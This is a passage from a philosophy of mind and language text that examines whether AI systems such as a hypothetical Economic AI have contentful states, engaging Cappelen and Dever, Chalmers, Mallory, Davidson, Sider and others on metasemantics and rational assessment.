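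We can build a similar table for the Economic AI. Suppose it gives one output a day, which depends only on whether each of three stock indices rose, fell or stayed level on each of the previous 30 days. Each day has 27 possibilities, so there are 27³⁰ possible histories, or about 9 × 10⁴². In principle, the engineers could write the AI's output next to each history, switch the AI off and use the table instead. The table would guide the economy exactly as well as the AI did.

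Cappelen and Dever don't have to say that the table has the same contents as the AI. It plays no simulation games, so part of what was supposed to ground the contents is missing. It also never reconfigures itself, so we can't assess how well it does so. (Its entries might inherit contents from the outputs the engineers copied, as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original, but only if those outputs had contents in the first place.)

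This is an advantage of their proposal over one that looks only at behaviour. But it also means that the AI's success in guiding the economy can't distinguish it from the table. The difference has to come from its internal games and the way it reconfigures itself, and Cappelen and Dever don't say what contents its internal states have.

### Quasi-beliefs, make-believe and ersatz meaning

Several philosophers have tried to explain why it is useful to attribute contents to machines without concluding that machines have them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the language models we interact with have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". In passages that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable, by an appropriate scheme, as that of a system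 that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is only stipulating what "quasi-belief" means. He calls interpretationism very controversial, and says that most philosophers don't think this kind of interpretability is enough for belief.

Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have them if it has a map of the apartment. By his definition, Block's machine has them too. He leaves open whether language models also have beliefs. The abstract of a lecture he gave under the same title describes the models as "at least" quasi-agents.

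Congdon complains that the definition dilutes any claim we make about language models. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and Congdon thinks we eventually have to decide whether a system has a quasi-belief or an actual one. That is fair if we want to know what language models are like, but a definition so easy to satisfy is useful for testing premise 2. Suppose a Roomba drives into a chair that somebody moved there after it made its map. We can say that its route was sensible given its quasi-beliefs and that one of them was false. This looks a good deal like rational assessment, and it doesn't require us to decide whether the Roomba believes anything. If quasi-contents can serve the point of content as well as contents can, serving that point isn't enough to make something a content. An interpretationist would answer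 that "quasi" adds nothing here, just as it would add nothing to call Alex's rock a quasi-doorstop while it held the door open.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people learn things by reading what chatbots print, when most major theories of meaning imply that it is meaningless. Mallory proposes that the outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful in a game of make-believe. The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is a real object that determines what we are to imagine. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. We can also use a game to learn about the prop itself. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find out where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot.

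Mallory treats pocket calculators in the same way. When a calculator shows 783 after we type 87 × 9, we treat the marks as the numeral we would have written if we had calculated correctly. In another game, where we turn the calculator upside down to spell words, the same marks would mean something else. The arithmetic game gives us knowledge because the calculator's outputs reliably match the results of arithmetic, and this match is not part of the fiction.

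Mallory also illustrates the approach with a story about ELIZA, though the account doesn't depend on it. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had the program imitate a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory points out that the secretary had watched him work on the program for months. If she had believed it was a person, she would presumably have thought she was meeting a new form of life, and might have worried about his switching it off at night. More plausibly, she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and doesn't want a colleague watching.

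That is a good defence of the secretary, but delusion and make-believe aren't the only possibilities. Suppose a commuter reads on an automated display that the next train leaves at 8:05. She understands the display because she has learned what such displays are signs of. She needn't believe that somebody is speaking to her, and she doesn't seem to be imagining it either.

Mallory holds that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a fictional character in a game of make-believe. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports an argument from Chalmers that suggests a different view. The shopping cart on Amazon's website runs on many computers around the world, but we don't conclude that it isn't real. It is a virtual cart that we can reliably put things in. The comparison may show that a chatbot is more real than a fictional character like Frodo, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has beliefs,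 since a shopping cart has none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an example in which the most useful interpretation is the wrong one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, which would make her sentence true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal.

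Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that speakers' intentions help to determine what is said, and argue more generally that words have no literal meaning on an occasion without intentions of the right kind. They think language models lack such intentions, so they hold that the outputs are meaningless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the equipment. We choose the animal because we are more likely to learn something that way. In doing so, we pretend that a competent speaker of English produced the sentence, and they call the meaning we attribute under this pretence "ersatz meaning".

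This is very close to the view in Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book that the right interpretation of an AI system is the one that lets its readers learn the most. But Cappelen and Dever also concluded that the outputs really are meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they aren't entirely clear what motivates this stronger claim.

They also doubt that causes could take the place of intentions. In the same book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. But a language model has only one stored representation for "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people. If a famous boxer were that representation's main source, a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. More fundamentally, most effects don't represent their causes.

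Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be wrong about intentions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and such an agent could intend "bat" to mean the animal. But this reply wouldn't save premise 2. The output would be meaningful because of the intention, which is itself a contentful state, and we would need some reason other than the usefulness of our interpretation to think ChatGPT had it.

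The three positions also differ over internal states. Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs in terms of behaviour, so a system can have one without containing any particular state that corresponds to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions and beliefs that meaning requires. Mallory separates what a chatbot's words mean from what its network represents, and notes that a parrot's brain may contain representations even if its speech means nothing. So someone could accept Mallory's account of SmartCredit's label and still hold that the 13,483 in the middle of the network represents large debts.

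### When an attribution has to be true

Suppose a drug harms a patient, and a court has to decide whether the doctor who prescribed it acted reasonably. The decision may depend on whether she believed that the patient had no allergies. The jurors can't settle this by pretending that she believed it, or by finding it convenient to describe her that way. If they condemn her for acting against a belief she didn't have, they have treated her unfairly.

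When we assess people in this way, the attribution justifies the verdict only if it is true. If this is the role premise 2 refers to, then anything that plays it is a content, as the premise requires, but we can't establish that the probability distributions play it without first knowing that the Economic AI really has them as contents. If the role is instead only to help us find faults in the AI and improve its guidance, we can check whether the distributions play it, but the engineers could find and correct the same faults even if the distributions were quasi-contents or part of a game of make-believe.

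A constitutive interpretationist would reject this choice. She would say that the jurors are wrong only because another interpretation better fits everything the doctor did and would have done. Similarly, if the interpretation that gives the Economic AI the distributions were at least as good as any other, and better than any description without contents, that would be enough to make the distributions its contents. This defence of premise 2 is coherent, but it depends on a theory that Cappelen and Dever treat as only one of several possible accounts of human content.

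## Whether a theory of content can be justified from a level above it

Cappelen and Dever place premise 2 in a theory of why certain facts and not others give a system its contents. This theory is one level above interpretationism, and they don't derive the premise from interpretationism itself. If there is such a level, they might be able to defend the premise without first deciding which account of human content is right.

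### What "because" means

In their book, Cappelen and Dever sort the facts about the name "Aristotle" into three levels. The semantic fact is that the name refers to Aristotle, and the metasemantic fact is that it does so because of a causal chain of uses. Facts at the third level explain why the chain has this role. One possible explanation is that we use names to pass on information.

The word "because" can introduce explanations at different levels. Ann owns her aunt's house because the aunt left it to her in a will and two witnesses signed it. The signatures have this effect because parliament passed a law about wills. Perhaps our purpose in using names plays the same role as the law. The chain would then make the name refer to Aristotle, and it would do so because of our purpose. In the terms of a note in Cappelen and Dever's paper, the purpose would ground a grounding claim.

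Cappelen and Dever also allow that the purpose could be an enabling condition, which must hold for the grounds to ground anything but isn't itself one of them. Someone who promised to return a book ought to return it because she promised. The promise binds her only if nobody forced her to make it, but the absence of force isn't another reason to return the book. They stay neutral between these two accounts.

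On either account, our purpose helps make it true that the name refers to Aristotle. But a purpose might only give theorists a reason to adopt a theory, and Cappelen and Dever's book uses the third level this way when it adapts human theories to AI systems. Such a reason needn't make anything true. Navigators have a good reason to use the theory of the celestial sphere, even though no such sphere exists. So on the existence reading, the argument about the Economic AI works only if "because" means that the purpose helps make it true that the system's states have content.

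### Purposes and dispositions

The fact that names would serve us better if chains fixed their reference also doesn't show that chains do fix it. Suppose some islanders exchange as much information as we do but always go by descriptions when they use names, and often get confused about whom they are discussing. Their names would serve them better if chains fixed their reference. But Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that if speakers had ignored the history of their names, a description theory would have been true of their language. So what the islanders do with names settles which theory is true of their language. The purpose of names could at most explain why people like us came to care about a name's history.

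The Economic AI has no such practice to connect the purpose of attributing content with the contents attributed. The probability distributions may suit our assessment of the system, but no community has settled on using its outputs to represent those distributions. The engineers' intentions might take the place of a practice, but the system is obscure to us, and we have to work out from the outside what its outputs could mean.

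Cohnitz and Haukioja put speakers' dispositions at the upper level, where Cappelen and Dever put the purpose of names. They ask what decides between internalism, on which facts about the speaker determine what her words mean, and externalism, on which facts about the world do. According to New Books Network's summary of their 2025 book, *Foundations for Metasemantics*, the deciding facts are a speaker's dispositions to use a term in certain ways and to revise her use when she learns something new. They defended a moderate form of this answer in *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*.

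Suppose a woman calls her ring gold, and a chemist tells her it is made of something else that looks the same. If she says it was never gold, then the nature of the metal matters to what she means by "gold", and externalism is true of her word. If she says anything with that look is gold, internalism fits better. So facts about the speaker can make externalism true.

This is a plausible account of "gold", but it assumes someone who already uses words. The Economic AI doesn't withdraw a word when a chemist corrects it. Eklund complicates the account for people too. He grants that a community's judgments might decide which particular theory fits its language, but suggests that some form of externalism could be a necessary truth. A creature may need the right relations to its surroundings to have any thoughts, and only then could facts inside it help settle which of its thoughts mean the same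 thing. If so, its dispositions can determine which theory of its content is correct only if something else has already given it content.

### Eklund's objection to the levels

If we can ask why the chain settles a name's reference, we can also ask why our purpose gives the chain this role, and then why that explanation is correct. Each question is more complicated than the last. Cappelen and Dever write, "we endorse this endless hierarchy of theorizing". They think people can grasp only part of it, and they themselves go no more than three levels above semantics.

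Eklund replies that this treats the hierarchy as only a practical problem. If the facts at each level determine the facts at the level below, an endless hierarchy is an endless chain of dependence, which many philosophers think is impossible.

How serious this is depends on what "because" means. If the higher levels only give us reasons to adopt theories, we can stop when we reach a reason that everyone accepts. If they are enabling conditions, they may not need further enabling conditions. The threat is greatest if the causal chain cannot determine reference until our purpose gives it that power, because something would then have to give the purpose its power, and so on without a beginning. Cappelen and Dever could say instead that the chain is enough by itself to make "Aristotle" refer to Aristotle, and that the higher levels explain why it is enough. An endless series of such explanations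 would be strange, but the name would already refer at the first step.

Eklund proposes to do without the hierarchy. A general metasemantics would explain what determines the meaning of any expression in any language, and theories of particular languages would be special cases of it. The law of gravity is general in a similar way. We can use it, with the masses and sizes of the Earth and the Moon, to derive that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface and about 1.6 near the Moon's. Nobody thinks this makes the law a "meta-law" that makes the two local rules true. Eklund thinks the principle of knowledge maximization is likewise just very general, and that it seems to belong to a higher level only because we can derive more specific claims from it.

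In another note, Cappelen and Dever consider a similar idea, that a single theory could state that being a name with a certain history grounds one content and that being a word like "and" with a certain role in inference grounds another. They aren't sure that the issue is more than terminological. They worry that one theory of everything might hide interesting patterns within particular areas. For example, there may be no single account of what makes a state pain in both humans and Martians.

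The choice matters a good deal for premise 2, though. On Eklund's view, the premise is a general metasemantic claim that whatever can play the role of contents in assessing a system is among its contents. A single counterexample would refute it, and the ticket machine looks like one. The premise would also compete with causal theories and other theories of content, so Cappelen and Dever couldn't use it as a neutral way to choose between those theories. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about the levels, the premise still has to imply the right conclusion about the ticket machine.

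### Excluding bizarre interpretations

Other philosophers have wanted a level above metasemantics for a different reason. Suppose "Aristotle" referred to Plato and "Plato" referred to Aristotle. Suppose also that "taught Alexander" applied to Plato if Aristotle taught Alexander, to Aristotle if Plato did, and to anyone else who taught him. "Aristotle taught Alexander" would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as it is now. If we adjusted all our other words to match, every sentence would keep its truth conditions. Hilary Putnam used exchanges like this to argue that nothing settles what our words refer to.

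A causal theory doesn't obviously help. A chain of uses connects the name "Aristotle" with Aristotle, but a more roundabout relation, which follows the chain and then exchanges Aristotle for Plato, connects the name with Plato. The theory would still have to explain why the first relation is reference and the second isn't.

Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, answers that reference has to help explain things, and gerrymandered relations don't. He imagines "gruegenes", properties that an organism has in virtue of the physical make-up of the nearest pair of blue jeans. With enough ingenuity, we could devise laws that correlate gruegenes with inheritance as closely as the real laws of genetics do, but biologists would still be right to reject those laws. Sider suggests that we can add this demand to any metasemantics. A causal theorist would then say that reference is a causal relation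 that also "carves at the joints", meaning it follows real divisions in the world.

Sider doesn't think a word always means the most natural candidate property. In some community, every object people call an "amulet" might happen to be gold, except for one silver ornament. Being gold is a more natural property than being an ornament that people wear for protection, but "amulet" obviously doesn't mean gold. Sider therefore rejects a simple theory on which natural properties can so easily override the way people use a word, but he still requires a theory to exclude bizarre cases.

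Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, looks instead to the role of semantic properties in wider theory, as Cappelen and Dever do. Drawing on Hartry Field, he argues that if all we need from a theory of reference is the right truth conditions for whole sentences, then ordinary reference and a version that swaps Aristotle and Plato work equally well. Our preference for ordinary reference is then a convention, like driving on the left. But some conventions are better than others. A rule that made everyone change sides at midday would still get people to work, but it would be needlessly complicated and much more dangerous.

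Field's argument raises a problem for Cappelen and Dever's explanation of names. Hearers who want to know whether Aristotle taught Alexander learn the same thing on the theory that uses the chain alone and on the theory that adds an exchange. The purpose of passing on information may favour the chain over descriptions, but it doesn't favour the chain alone over the chain followed by an exchange. To prefer the chain alone, we need to appeal to simplicity or to some further purpose that reference serves.

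Exchanging Buy and Sell in the Economic AI's outputs is a worse problem, because it changes what a whole output represents. If our assessment comes out the same either way, then the choice between the two distributions is also a convention as far as the point of content is concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the output represents one of them rather than the other. Sider's demand for simplicity might help if a high first number in the output normally went with purchases in the internal games, since the relation without the exchange would be simpler. But then the games and the demand for simplicity would determine the content, and the point of content would contribute nothing to the choice.

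### Kawczyński's four criteria

Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, proposes four requirements for a theory at this level and applies them to magnetism and biosemantics. Magnetism is David Lewis's idea, which Sider adapted, that words tend to refer to natural properties. Biosemantics is Ruth Millikan's theory that meanings depend on evolved functions. The table gives Kawczyński's verdicts on both and adds the purpose of attributing content for comparison.

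| Requirement | Magnetism | Biosemantics | The point of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes indeterminacy about what words or states mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rests on non-linguistic facts and fits the science of them | Yes, but emptily, because it fits any science | Yes | Partly |
| Lets us compare metasemantic theories | Technically, but not in practice | Yes | In some cases |
| Allows different theories for different parts of language | Yes | Yes | Yes |

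Kawczyński treats the requirement about indeterminacy as all or nothing, so a theory that fails it is ruled out. The other requirements are matters of degree. An appeal to the purpose of attributing content fails the indeterminacy requirement because it can't settle which of the swapped contents a state has without something like Lewis's principle of charity.

Biosemantics probably doesn't pass either. Toads try to eat strips of cardboard that are shaped and move like worms. The function of the toad's visual state could be to detect food or to detect things with that shape and motion, and Kawczyński grants for the sake of argument that biosemantics can't tell us which. He argues that it doesn't have to at the upper level, because the facts of evolution are determinate even if our theory of them isn't, and it is enough that some function is responsible for the meaning. But snapping at things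 with that shape and motion helped the toad's ancestors because those things were usually food. This history fits both descriptions of the function, so there may be no further fact about which is correct. Similarly, two distributions make equally good sense of the Economic AI, so it wouldn't help Cappelen and Dever to say that one of them makes the best sense of it even if we can't tell which.

The requirement may be too strict, since Lewis allowed that a few cases have no determinate answer. Also, Cappelen and Dever introduced the third level mainly to recognize an alien metasemantics as a metasemantics, which is a different task from removing indeterminacy.

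The purpose of attributing content does well on the second requirement if the relevant facts are about how the AI guides an economy, but badly if they are about whether its internal changes are rational, because we may not be able to describe those facts without mentioning contents. On the third requirement, it gives a reason to prefer chains to descriptions but can't rule out swapping Aristotle and Plato.

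The fourth requirement suits Cappelen and Dever best, because they introduced the level to allow different theories for people and machines. In *Meta-Metasemantics, or the Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, Nowak and Michaelson (2021) favour a similar pluralism within human language, since they doubt that a single theory explains what fixes the meaning of a context-sensitive expression, such as "that", on each occasion.

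Ori Simchen objects to justifying a theory of content from a level above it. According to Kawczyński's *In Defence of Metametasemantics*, Simchen thinks the higher theory would absorb the metasemantic theories below it and leave them with less to explain. Kawczyński rejects this argument, and the example of names gives some reason to agree with him. We can know that we use names to pass on information and still need the causal chain to determine whom "Aristotle" refers to.

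### Lions, oceans and further levels

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever take this to mean that a lion's form of life is too different from ours. They aren't sure what a form of life is, but they offer their own version of the thought. On this version, contents have the role they do for us because we perceive things, keep track of particular objects, trade information and act on our evidence. All of this could have been different, and a creature's contents can guide us only if they have a similar enough role in its life.

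They are fairly optimistic about lions, which resemble us in many of these ways. At the other extreme is the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals or states that track the world. AI systems resemble us in an unusual mixture of ways. Cappelen and Dever thought when they wrote the paper that an AI system plausibly had no desires, fears or direct control of a body, which made it less like us than a lion is. But a system that sorts malignant tumours from benign ones, or ducks from everything else, draws distinctions we also draw, and we built it to do so.

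The hardest case is a system with nothing analogous to action or to managing evidence. Cappelen and Dever suggest going up another level and asking what action and rational assessment are for, in the hope of finding something the system shares with us. They see no limit in principle to how often we could do this, but they find it natural to think we must stop somewhere, perhaps at our wish to communicate with the system or to learn from it.

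They don't carry out the ascent, and it is hard to see how it would help. Suppose we assess one another's actions partly to get better results from one another. Our assessments of the system may play the same role, because we can adjust it to get better results, but we adjust water pumps for the same reason. In their book, Cappelen and Dever warn against abstracting so far that a theory of content requires only "some kind of relation to the external environment", which they consider too vacuous to be useful. Each further level carries the same risk. And if we could always answer a failure by going higher, nothing would ever count against crediting a system with contents. Alex could then defend crediting his rock with contents by saying that we hadn't yet gone high enough.

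Biologists face a similar choice with hearts. An insect's heart is a long tube, quite unlike ours, but it makes sense to call it a heart because it pumps fluid round the body. A jellyfish gets nutrients to its cells through canals connected to its stomach. It is better to say that jellyfish have no heart, and to describe the canals, than to go up a level, define a heart as whatever distributes nutrients, and conclude that the canals are an alien heart. Likewise, if a system has nothing like action or evidence, we may do better to describe what it does without attributing contents to it.

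## Systems that neither act nor update beliefs as humans do

The Economic AI is closer to us than a system with nothing like action or evidence. According to Premise 3 of Cappelen and Dever's argument, what it does is similar enough to acting and changing one's beliefs for contents to play the same role in assessing it. This raises the question of how similar is similar enough.

### Removing the human details

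In their book, Cappelen and Dever illustrate the need for anthropocentric abstraction with a man called Jones, who sees a snake. His experience represents a snake, not just a thin strip of black, red and yellow. A theorist might say this is because Jones belongs to a species that evolved among dangerous snakes and benefited from recognizing them. AI systems have no parents or predators, so this explanation doesn't apply to them as it stands. But perhaps evolution matters to content only because it selects for what works. Training does that too, so a theorist could drop the reference to predators, keep the idea of selection, and apply the result to a program that recognizes snakes in photographs.

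A theory on which only creatures that talk can act for reasons abstracts too little from the human case, because it leaves out dogs and babies, whose states seem to have content. Abstracting too much lets in almost everything. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever mention that someone who follows Davidson might replace perception with data input and action with data output. A supermarket till has both, though nobody thinks it has beliefs.

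Cappelen and Dever say we have to find the "abstractive sweet spot" by comparing AI systems with ourselves in detail. For example, people design AI systems, most of which do only one kind of task, and it is often unclear where one program ends and another begins. To decide which of these differences matter, Cappelen and Dever look to the role that contents play. A theory of content can leave out evolution if contents can play that role without it.

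This advice doesn't help with premise 3, because premise 3 generalizes the purpose of attributing content. It extends that purpose from judging whether a person acts and changes her mind rationally to judging how well a machine guides an economy and configures itself. We can't determine whether this is still the same purpose by appealing to the purpose of attributing content.

### Judging a bridge

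An engineer can judge a bridge by how well it carries traffic, but also by the changes inside it. When a 100-metre steel bridge warms by 30°C, it grows about 36 millimetres longer, and the gaps at its ends have to close by that much. With gaps totalling 50 millimetres, the bridge handles the heat well, but with only 20 its deck may buckle.

The central objection to premise 3 is that we can assess both what a bridge does in the world and how it changes internally, yet a bridge doesn't represent anything. Judging how well a thing does what it is for is performance assessment, which applies to anything with a purpose, but rational assessment requires an agent whose states represent things and aim at things.

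To find out whether a system is open to rational assessment, we can ask three questions about it:

- Can it be mistaken, as opposed to broken?
- Does our verdict on a change in its states depend on what those states are about?
- Would a description that doesn't mention content give us the same verdicts?

Someone who mistakes a wax apple for a real one may have nothing wrong with her eyes or brain. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, contrasts such mistakes with failed predictions in physics. If an electron didn't attract a positively charged particle, physicists would take this as evidence against their theory, not as a mistake by the electron. But when someone misapplies her concept of an apple, we don't conclude that it was never a concept of apples.

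Cappelen and Dever could accept the question about descriptions without content. They say in their book that we take talk of content less seriously for calculators than for people because we can learn everything we want to know about a calculator from an account of its circuits. People and advanced AI systems behave in complicated ways that we can't understand by looking at their smallest parts. But such complexity isn't enough to show that a system's states have content. Nobody can understand a hurricane by following its molecules either, and meteorologists describe hurricanes in terms of pressure, wind and warm water. We should therefore compare a description in terms of content with any good description that leaves content out, and not only with one in terms of the smallest parts.

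If the bridge's deck buckles, any mistake about the weather was the builders', not the bridge's. We can judge the closing gaps by their width, without mentioning content.

### A lamp under the thermostat

A thermostat is a harder case. In an old-fashioned one, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, and at 20°C it breaks a circuit and turns off the boiler. Suppose someone puts a lamp just below the thermostat. The strip warms to 25°C, the boiler stays off, and the room cools to 14°C.

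Suppose the strip in a thermostat is at 25°C but the room is cooler. Nothing is broken, because the strip bends exactly as the manufacturer intended. If the bend represents the temperature of the strip, it is accurate. It is inaccurate only if it represents the temperature of the room, and we say that it does because people in the house want the room to be warm, so we are assigning the content, as we do with a fuel gauge.

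We can see what has gone wrong without this assigned content. The room is cold, and the boiler is off because the lamp has made the strip warmer than the room. We can tell from this that the thermostat has done badly, why it has, and that we should move the lamp.

A defender of machine content might compare the thermostat to a woman who decides that it's going to rain because somebody has painted her window grey. Her belief is reasonable but false, and the thermostat similarly worked as designed, but in misleading conditions. But a bridge can also work as designed in conditions its makers didn't foresee. Working as designed counts as responding sensibly to evidence only if the system already has evidence.

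### The dog under the oak

Norman Malcolm told a story in 1972 about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches, and we naturally say that it thinks the cat went up the oak.

The dog is healthy, so it seems mistaken rather than broken. We can also say that it was wrong about where the cat was but sensible to bark up the oak, because it had last seen the cat heading there. If it had watched the cat climb the maple and barked up the oak anyway, that would have been foolish. Whether we call the barking sensible depends on where the dog took the cat to be.

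We might be able to reach this verdict without mentioning content, by saying that the dog just has a habit of running to wherever a cat was last heading. But we would have to add another habit if the dog ran to the maple when a twig snapped there, and another if it checked both trees the next time it chased the cat. We would expect both behaviors if the dog wants to catch the cat and can change its view of where the cat is. This gives us a reason to mention content that we didn't have with the thermostat, though it doesn't prove that no list of habits would do.

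Davidson discussed the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) and denied that the dog thinks anything. One of his reasons was that it's unclear what the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, for example, it's unclear whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson doubted that the dog could even think of the oak as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

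This is a good reason to be careful about the words we use to report what the dog thinks. But to judge the barking, we only need to know that the dog takes the cat to be up there and not over there. *Donald Davidson*, a university teaching page about the essay, connects it with Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow. Wittgenstein denies the dog the complicated expectation but allows it the simpler one.

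Davidson's main argument was that a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs language to have that concept. In support, he gave the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson held that the man can be surprised only if he is aware that his belief has changed, and that this awareness is itself a belief about a belief.

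Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. It can mean what psychologists test for when they check whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. It can also mean the ability to attribute mental states of some kind, or just the idea that there is a way things are, regardless of what anyone believes. Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails on each of these readings, and that its premises are all true only if we switch readings partway through.

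Most three-year-olds fail the usual tests of false belief, but they surely have beliefs. They may well have the idea that there is a way things are, but it is unclear why a dog would need language to have that idea too. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, the central section of her paper, Roskies adds that the demanding concept of belief isn't required by Davidson's later account either, on which the interaction between two creatures settles what their thoughts refer to.

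Roskies also thinks that Davidson's method of interpretation should apply to animals. Davidson would have attributed beliefs to a person who never spoke, based on what the person did, and animals do many of the same things. He reasoned that animals aren't rational because they lack beliefs, whereas Roskies argues that they have beliefs because they behave rationally. She cites studies in which animals' choices about where to look for food are close to optimal according to decision theory.

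But efficient foraging may be no more than good performance. Roskies says that all animals show some degree of practical rationality, since every species alive today has succeeded in getting what it needs. Plants have too. A root grows towards water, which the plant needs, and botanists can explain this growth in terms of moisture and chemicals. If success is enough for rationality, we have abstracted too far, whereas Davidson abstracted too little. The dog's barking, its run to the maple and its later caution are better evidence, because we can explain all three by where the dog takes the cat to be.

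### Good advice from bad probabilities

Suppose the Economic AI advises a country for two years. Its output assigns percentages to Buy, Sell and Wait, and we interpret these as its probabilities for what a player in its simulation games will do next. It observes 100 players before it starts advising and 100 more each year. A similar country that gets no advice keeps growing at 2% a year.

| | Players who have bought, sold and waited so far | Probabilities that this record supports | Probabilities in the AI's output | Annual growth |
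|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60, 30, 10 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2% |
| After one year | 80, 100, 20 | 40%, 50%, 10% | 75%, 15%, 10% | 2.5% |
| After two years | 90, 180, 30 | 30%, 60%, 10% | 85%, 5%, 10% | 3% |

The advice works. Perhaps real traders invest more when the first number is high, and the engineers tuned the AI to take advantage of this. But if the percentages are the AI's probabilities, the AI updates them very badly. In the second year, 80 of the 100 new players sold, and the AI lowered its probability for selling from 15% to 5%.

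Contents were supposed to help us assess both how the AI guides the economy and how it changes internally, but here it guides the economy well and changes internally in a bad way. This can happen with people too. Nora's neighbour became far too confident of rain and took an umbrella, which may have kept him dry. We could say that he reasoned badly and was lucky, because we already knew that he had beliefs. But we treated the AI's percentages as probabilities because this made the best sense of it as something we could assess. If the engineers responded to our criticism by making the percentages follow the record, growth might fall back to 2%.

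Cappelen and Dever could reply that they ask only how well the AI configures itself to spot opportunities, and that a change that raises growth is good by that standard. But then we are assessing the AI's internal changes as we assessed the gaps in the bridge, and we would reach the same verdict even if the numbers had no content.

They might instead interpret the percentages as recommendations about how often to buy, sell and wait. Buying while everybody else sells can be excellent advice, so the AI's changes might be reasonable after all. We could test this with simulations in which buying from a selling crowd loses money. If the percentage for buying then fell, we would have some evidence that it was a recommendation. If it stayed at 85%, we wouldn't have that evidence, and we shouldn't look for another interpretation just to make the AI seem reasonable.

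Until we have such evidence, the AI looks more like the thermostat than the dog. We can call it mistaken about the players only if its output represents what they will do. If Alfred instead describes the output numbers as settings that raise growth, the engineers still have everything they need to judge the AI's performance.

The difficulty is worse for systems with contents that we can't express. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that researchers could locate a state inside a language model, manipulate it, and measure its effects on the model's behaviour, even if no human concept adequately expresses what the state represents. This might let them predict the model and improve its performance, but they couldn't judge whether a change from one such state to another was reasonable, because they wouldn't know what either state was about. So the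 more alien a system's contents are, the less we can use them for rational assessment. This is awkward for Cappelen and Dever, who appeal to rational assessment to recognize alien contents.

### Whose purposes set the standard

A farmer takes a pig into the woods to find truffles that he can sell. The pig smells one under an oak, digs it up and eats it. The farmer is annoyed, but the pig was right about where the truffle was, and digging was a good way to get what it wanted. If the farmer later decides to let his pigs eat the truffles, he will judge the same behaviour a success. Our judgement of whether it made sense for the pig to dig won't change, because it depends on the pig's aims.

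The Economic AI is different. If a new government thinks the economy is overheating and wants growth of only 1%, an output that counted as a success last month now counts as a failure, though the AI itself hasn't changed. A standard that changes whenever the users change their minds is probably not the AI's own.

Cappelen and Dever openly rely on our purposes. Their book describes most AI systems as single-purpose tools whose contents need to help make sense of the jobs we give them. They also want an interpretation to increase our knowledge, though they allow that artificial systems, if they have interests, might interpret us or one another by different principles. Relying on the user's purposes seems a reasonable way to choose between possible contents of a tool's output. But it doesn't show that a system has content in its own right, just as it didn't in the case of the thermostat, where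 the people in the house supplied both the purpose and the content.

Cappelen and Dever could say that it doesn't matter where an aim came from. Farmers bred and trained sheepdogs to gather sheep, but a sheepdog still wants to gather them. This is a fair point. The way the dog pursues the aim makes it the dog's own. If a fallen tree blocks the path, the dog finds another way round, and it may go on gathering sheep when nobody has told it to. An AI system might likewise acquire an aim from its engineers. But to credit the Economic AI with the aim of raising growth, we would want to know whether it tries something new when growth falls and the engineers leave it alone, or repeats the same advice until somebody adjusts it.

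The standards for belief depend much less on anyone's purposes. If 180 of 300 players have sold, that is evidence that the next one will sell, regardless of what growth the government wants. So if the AI could detect errors in its expectations, we could assess its internal changes without using a standard set by its designers.

### Errors that a system can detect for itself

Buckner bases a state's content on the system's own ability to detect when it has misrepresented the world and to change so that it does better. He developed this theory mainly for animals, but the ability it describes could replace human belief updating in premise 3.

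He starts from a problem with Fred Dretske's theory, on which a state in an animal's brain represents whatever it was a sign of in the past, when learning gave it control over the animal's behaviour. If the state had to be a perfect sign, the animal couldn't make mistakes while it was learning, but real animals do. If an imperfect sign is enough, the theory doesn't settle what the state represents, as in the toad's case, since a bird that learned to catch flies had a state that was a sign of flies, of prey and of small dark specks.

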